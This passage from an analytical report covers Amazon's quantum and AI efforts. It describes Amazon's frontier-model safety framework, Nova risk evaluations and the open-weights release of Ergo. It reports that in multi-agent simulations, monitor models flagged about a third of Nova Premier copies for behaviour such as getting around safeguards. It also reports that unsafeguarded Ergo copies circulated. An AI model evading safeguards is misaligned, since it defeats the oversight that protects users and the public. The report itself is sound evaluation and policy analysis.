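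But the hardest parts of making Ocelot have little to do with Annapurna's work. Annapurna designs digital logic for TSMC to manufacture, while Ocelot's performance depends on how long a film of tantalum can hold a few photons. For now, expertise in tantalum defects is more useful to the project than expertise in laying out chips like Trainium. Amazon's materials scientists had to develop their own way of processing the metal. Brandão told Fortune that the team "can't just rely on the conventional approaches" to making chips and needed new materials with fewer defects.

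Control electronics are a more promising area to share. Putterman and colleagues worked out the corrections in software after each experiment had finished, but a working quantum computer would have to do this continuously. If half of a machine's 100,000 qubits were ancillas and it checked them every 2.8 microseconds, it would produce about 18 gigabits of results a second. Amazon's Nitro hardware already gives one type of server more than 30 times that much network capacity, so moving the data would be manageable. Finding the errors before the next results pile up would be harder, and probably calls for the kind of special chip that Annapurna is good at designing.

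AI might help there too. Chen, Peng and the rest of the Chinese team used a neural network to find the errors in their logical qubits. Such a network would be tiny compared with Ergo and would have to produce its output within microseconds, so FMR's work on large language models would be of limited help. Amazon could still train the network on Trainium.

No joint result was publicly known by December 2026. The clearest published link between the teams predates the group. At the end of the Ocelot paper, Putterman and colleagues thank DeSantis and Nafea Bshara, a co-founder of Annapurna, among others at AWS, for their "involvement and support". They don't describe what either man contributed, but DeSantis evidently knew the project more than a year before Jassy put him in charge of it. His familiarity with it may be the simplest explanation for the move.

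The remaining argument for this grouping is that DeSantis knows from running Annapurna what it takes to fund hardware long before it earns anything. At Ocelot's launch, Amazon compared it with Graviton, which became a leading cloud chip only after years of development. A cloud manager with customers waiting for servers might find it easier to cut a quantum laboratory. But a new cloud chip takes a few years and has an obvious market from the start, while Ocelot's successors may need a decade and might lose to a different kind of qubit.

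QuEra could test that patience as early as 2028. If Libra works, AWS will be renting out a quantum computer with hundreds of logical qubits while DeSantis asks Jassy for money to build Amazon's own. He already has to justify funding FMR, whose models compete with Anthropic's on Bedrock.

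## How the group's models are tested for severe risks

Amazon's Frontier Model Safety Framework contains its rules for deciding whether a model is too dangerous to release, and it covers FMR's models as well as Nova. Amazon published the framework for the Paris AI summit in February 2025, ten months before Jassy announced DeSantis's group. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, gave Amazon feedback while it was writing the framework. According to METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies*, developers with such policies usually name some dangerous capabilities, test their models for them, and promise stronger protection when a model gets close to having them.

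### Three thresholds

| Domain | What a model must be able to do to cross Amazon's threshold |
|---|---|
| Chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear (CBRN) weapons | Teach a non-expert, interactively and at an expert's level, to reliably make and use such a weapon |
| Offensive cyber operations | Enable a moderately skilled attacker to find new, valuable vulnerabilities and to automate the development and use of attacks on them |
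| Automated AI research | Replace human researchers completely in developing and deploying models that pose severe risks |

In the first two domains, a model's help counts only if it gives "material uplift" beyond public research and tools. An uplift study measures this by giving two groups the same task and letting only one use the model. Amazon mentions internet search as an existing tool but doesn't say whether other companies' models count too. If they do, the threshold becomes harder to reach each time a rival releases a strong model, because a new Amazon model then adds less to what people can already get.

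The threshold for AI research is so high that a model that did nine-tenths of the researchers' work would still be below it. Amazon's main promise concerns public release, but a company could speed up dangerous research with a model it used only internally.

### From the test to the decision

Amazon promises to test models during training, before release, and again before any update that could make a released model much more capable. The process has four steps:

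1. Evaluators find out the most a model can do in each domain. They use benchmarks, uplift studies and red teaming, in which experts try to get harmful help from the model.
2. If the model reaches a threshold, the evaluators tell the senior vice president for the team that built it, the chief security officer and legal counsel.
3. Senior leaders review and approve a plan for safeguards. Some safeguards stop users from drawing out the dangerous ability, and others stop outsiders from getting at the weights or switching off the protections.
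4. Evaluators test the model again with the safeguards in place, and senior leaders decide whether to release it.

If the safeguards don't work well enough, Amazon holds the model back until it has better ones. It doesn't commit to withholding any model permanently, however dangerous. It also promises to publish information about the tests in connection with each launch.

The senior vice president in the second step was presumably Prasad when Amazon wrote the framework, and is now almost certainly DeSantis. *AWS unveils open-weight AI model Ergo* (Mzekandaba, 2026) describes DeSantis as the senior vice president leading the AGI unit, which built Ergo. Amazon has not said publicly that the evaluators report to him. If they do, he has a conflict of interest, because a failed test could delay the model he is counting on to meet his goal for 2027. The chief security officer and the lawyers have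 less reason to hurry, but the framework gives neither a veto. It also doesn't define "senior leadership" or give outsiders a role in the decision.

Amazon committed to revisiting the framework at least once a year. Its evaluators were still citing the original in January 2026, and no newer version had been found by December. Part of the text is out of date because it lists Amazon's AGI Lab in San Francisco among the company's investments in AI safety, and Amazon decided to close that site in July 2026.

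### Nova Premier

The first evaluation covered Nova Premier, which was then Amazon's most capable model and has since been withdrawn. Krishna, Mehrabi and colleagues (2025) concluded in *Evaluating the Critical Risks of Amazon's Nova Premier* that the model was safe to release, though some of their results were less reassuring.

Nemesys Insights, an outside firm, put 120 questions to Premier, half on synthetic biology and half on microbiology and ways of delivering biological agents. Three experts scored each answer without seeing each other's scores. Premier refused 17 per cent of the questions, partly avoided another 18 per cent, and answered the other 78 questions directly. Experts had marked 44 of those 78 as questions Premier definitely should not answer. By Nemesys's count, Premier failed to refuse 61 per cent of the questions it should have refused. Its direct answers averaged 8.7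 out of 10 for accuracy and 6.6 for completeness.

Nemesys decided that Premier had a capability "necessary but not sufficient" to cross the biological threshold. That is reasonable, because a good answer to one question is not nearly enough to build a working weapon. But the result shows little about Premier's safeguards except that they often failed, and it provides no evidence about chemical, radiological or nuclear weapons.

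Amazon's own security staff ran the cyber tests. They tried to get Premier to write malware that security software wouldn't detect, and to find since-fixed flaws in old versions of open-source programs. They judged its guardrails adequate but published no scores for this part. Premier also attempted 40 "capture the flag" challenges, in which the solver breaks into a practice system to find a hidden piece of text. In one, Amazon's content filters stopped it before it had written the final attack. Krishna and colleagues took this as a sign of safety, but it also means they tested the model and its filters together, when the framework's first step is supposed to find the most the model can do.

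METR noticed the same problem in the AI research tests. It reviewed transcripts of six tasks from RE-Bench, a set of machine-learning engineering problems, and found that each of Premier's solutions either didn't work or was much worse than the reference solution. It concluded that Premier was below the threshold. METR also read the logs of simulations in which copies of Premier worked together or competed. It advised Amazon to repeat some of these trials with the safeguards off, because filters had been running and might have been masking the model's abilities.

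In those simulations, other AI models scored each copy's behaviour for problems such as getting around safeguards. They flagged 32.2 per cent of Premier's copies, compared with 17.4 per cent of the older Nova Pro's. After a review, Amazon decided that none of the behaviour crossed a threshold.

### Nova 2 Lite

The next evaluation, *Evaluating Nova 2.0 Lite model under Amazon’s Frontier Model Safety Framework* (Krishna, Memelli and colleagues, 2026), appeared in January 2026. The table shows Amazon's scores as percentages.

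| Test | Task | Nova Pro (first generation) | Nova Premier | Nova 2 Lite |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| WMDP-Bio | Multiple-choice questions on hazardous biology | 82 | 84 | 82 |
| WMDP-Chem | The same for chemistry | 63 | 66 | 71 |
| ProtocolQA | Fixing an error in a laboratory procedure | 34 | 48 | 49 |
| BioLP-Bench | The same, with written answers | 11 | 23 | 24 |
| Virology Capabilities Test | Solving problems in virus experiments | 15 | 30 | 29 |
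| Cybench, unguided | Capture-the-flag challenges | 2.5 | 2.5 | 10 |
| Cybench, guided | The same, with step-by-step help | 7.5 | 7.5 | 15 |

Despite its low price, Lite roughly matched the old flagship in biology and beat it at hacking. It solved four of the 40 Cybench challenges without guidance, while the older models had solved one. That is a gain of 7.5 percentage points, which Krishna and colleagues wrongly describe as a 7.5 per cent improvement. The score is still low, and most of the gain came on the easiest challenges.

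Lite scored higher on the virology test than expert virologists, who average 22.1 per cent even with internet access. It can still be below the CBRN threshold because a written test doesn't measure whether a beginner could carry out the laboratory work.

Nemesys examined the CBRN risk more directly this time, in a study with nearly 800 participants. It found that Lite was below the overall threshold but did improve the scientific and technical parts of planning a radiological attack. Amazon responded with stronger filters and more monitoring of related topics. The study was a big advance on the 120 questions for Premier, but Krishna and colleagues don't report how much Lite helped or how many people worked without it, so outsiders can't tell how close Lite came to the threshold.

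For the cyber domain, testers connected Lite to practice networks from Hack The Box, a security training service. Lite worked alone, then with extra information where it had failed, and then alongside a person. The testers found only a marginal improvement, in cloud security. The report names no outside reviewer for this domain.

METR again judged Lite to be below the AI research threshold. It relied mainly on RE-Bench transcripts and benchmark scores that Amazon supplied, along with information meant to rule out a serious underestimate of its abilities. The conclusion is convincing because Lite's failures were fairly basic. In one task, it designed a language model but didn't train it. But METR's statement covers only automated AI research, so it doesn't support the broader claim by Krishna and colleagues that external reviewers agreed Lite was safe for public release.

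Amazon said it would publish reports on other Nova 2 models as they went on general sale. No such report has emerged for Nova 2 Pro, which Amazon launched only as a preview.

### Ergo's missing evaluation

No published risk evaluation of Ergo had been found by 5 December 2026, four days after its release. Amazon may well have tested it, since the framework covers all the frontier models Amazon develops and the launch post calls Ergo a "frontier open-weights model". In September, Amazon also publicly called for "rigorous testing" of AI, according to Reuters' *Amazon Enters AI Safety Fray, Calls For "Rigorous Testing," Safeguards* (2026).

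A report may follow; the one on Nova 2 Lite came out eight weeks after that model went on sale. Such a delay does limited harm with a closed model, because Amazon can still add a filter or withdraw the model if outsiders spot a problem. But Amazon can't recall copies of Ergo that people have already downloaded.

The older evaluations can't replace a new one. Nova 2 Lite could often find a weakness in a program but not turn it into a working attack. Building an attack takes persistence in writing, running and correcting code, which is what Amazon built Ergo for. Ergo therefore most needs testing in cyber operations, the one domain where Amazon's published evaluations had no outside reviewer. Ergo's low scores in science and machine learning suggest it is further from the other two thresholds, though those benchmarks don't measure dangerous abilities directly.

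Open release also removes many of the safeguards that Amazon describes in the framework.

| Safeguard | On Bedrock | In a downloaded copy |
|---|---|---|
| Removing dangerous material from the training data | Works | Works, unless someone trains the model on such material |
| Training the model to refuse harmful requests | Works | Further training can undo it |
| Training the model to resist harmful fine-tuning | Works, and Amazon controls the service | Works until someone finds a way around it |
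| Filters on requests and answers | Work | Only if the operator adds them |
| Fixing problems after release | Works | Only if the operator installs the fix |

Amazon dealt with Nova 2 Lite's radiological problem through filters and monitoring, which are not included when a model's weights are released. If Ergo has a similar weakness, Amazon can fix it for Bedrock customers but not for people who run the weights elsewhere.

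Ergo's licence forbids users to deliberately bypass the model's safeguards. A day after the release, Cornelißen (2026) reported in *Amazon Ergo: Was die Lizenz erlaubt*, an article on the German site KIberblick, that versions without the safeguards were already circulating on Hugging Face. He is the only known source for this, but it would not be surprising, because once one person with the skill and hardware has retrained the model, anyone else can download the result.

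Running such a copy is harder. Cornelißen reports that the smallest official version needs at least four of Nvidia's GB300 GPUs or eight of its B200s. Most individuals couldn't run it, but a criminal group that can rent servers could. People who use Ergo through a hosting company are easier to supervise, because the host can filter and record requests. Hosting companies with annual revenue above $20 million need a separate contract with Amazon, which could use the contract to require filtering and recording.

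A useful test of an open model would therefore include the most dangerous version that people are likely to make from it. Evaluators would fine-tune a copy to obey harmful requests, train it further on hacking tasks, give it good tools and measure what it could do. METR's advice to test Premier without its filters was a step toward such a test.

Amazon's framework requires measures to keep outsiders from accessing the weights of a model that crosses any of its three thresholds. Amazon released Ergo's weights openly, which implies that it judged the model to be below all three. The public has not seen the evidence for that judgement.

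### What the law may require

The EU and California both use the amount of computation in training to decide which models need extra scrutiny. For a model like Ergo, a good approximation is:

operations = 6 × active parameters × training tokens

About two of the six operations are used to predict the next token, and the other four to calculate how to adjust the parameters. Ergo has 55 billion active parameters, so it needs about 330 billion operations per token.

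| Training tokens | Total operations | Legal line |
|---|---|---|
| 15 trillion (as for Meta's Llama 3) | 5 × 10²⁴ | Below both |
| 30 trillion | 10²⁵ | EU |
| 300 trillion | 10²⁶ | California |

The number of tokens used to train Ergo isn't public. Ergo would cross the EU's threshold if it was trained on twice as much text as Meta used for Llama 3 in 2024, which is plausible for a model from late 2026. Reaching California's threshold would take twenty times as much text as Llama 3, which is very unlikely. The formula omits some of the computation for attention and doesn't fully count reinforcement learning, so the true total is somewhat higher, but probably not by enough to change the conclusion about California.

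Under the EU's AI Act, as adopted in 2024, regulators presume that a general-purpose model trained with more than 10²⁵ operations poses a "systemic risk". Its developer must notify the European Commission, test the model (including by trying to make it misbehave), reduce serious risks, report serious incidents and keep the model secure. The developer can contest this label, and the Commission can also apply it to a model below the threshold. Open-source models are exempt from some of the Act's other duties, but not from these. The Act applies to Ergo because Amazon offers it in Europe and, as Cornelißen notes, licenses it there through a company in Luxembourg. Amazon could comply with the Act without publishing its full test results.

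California's law, SB 53, has applied since 1 January 2026, and National Law Review's *California’s SB 53* (2026) described its main duties as in effect in July. According to Nelson Mullins' *California SB 53*, it covers developers that train or start to train a frontier model. The law defines such a model as one trained with more than 10²⁶ operations. Developers with annual revenue above $500 million, a threshold Amazon exceeds, must also publish a safety framework and send the state an assessment, normally every three months, of the catastrophic risks from models they use internally. National Law Review's *California Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act Establishes New Compliance Frameworks* (2026) lists both duties among the law's six main obligations.

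A large developer also has to publish a summary of its risk assessment by the time it releases a new frontier model. If Ergo were above California's threshold, Amazon would have had to publish one by 1 December. Ergo is almost certainly below the threshold, so only Amazon's own framework requires the company to publish a summary.

### For and against releasing the weights

DeSantis defended the release at re:Invent by saying that access to a model's weights "puts you in control of AI". Companies can run Ergo on their own hardware or adapt it with their own data. He said customers who wanted a good open model had mostly been limited to Chinese ones, which left them worried about security, continued supply and new regulations. A security team could also use Ergo to look for flaws in private code without sending that code to another company.

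Much of the industry agrees with him. In July 2026, when the Trump administration was considering limits on open-weights models, Nvidia organized an open letter against the idea. Masnick reports in *ai safety*, a series of posts on Techdirt, that OpenAI and Google signed a few days late and that Anthropic didn't sign. Anthropic, in which Amazon is a large investor, had never released an open-weights model. It said it opposed a ban, but Masnick thought the restrictions it wanted would remove most of what makes such models useful.

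The case against releasing a model's weights is that the benefits are spread over many users while a single misuse could be very harmful, and that Amazon can't reverse the decision if it proves wrong. Open weights also make misuse harder to detect. Amazon can notice someone on Bedrock who spends a week looking for ways into a hospital's network, but it wouldn't know about the same work on a private server.

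Amazon's best defence is that Ergo adds little to what attackers already have. Cornelißen puts Ergo's score on Artificial Analysis's Intelligence Index at 38, compared with 47 for Kimi K3.1 Pro, which anyone can also download. An attacker who wants the strongest open model would probably choose Kimi. That argument is fairly persuasive for Ergo, but a general index doesn't measure hacking, and Ergo might be better than Kimi at some hacking tasks.

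The same defence becomes dangerous if every developer uses it, because the total risk can keep growing even when each release is only slightly more capable than the last. It would also fail if FMR overtakes Kimi, as Amazon hopes, because Amazon could no longer point to a stronger public model and would need test results instead.
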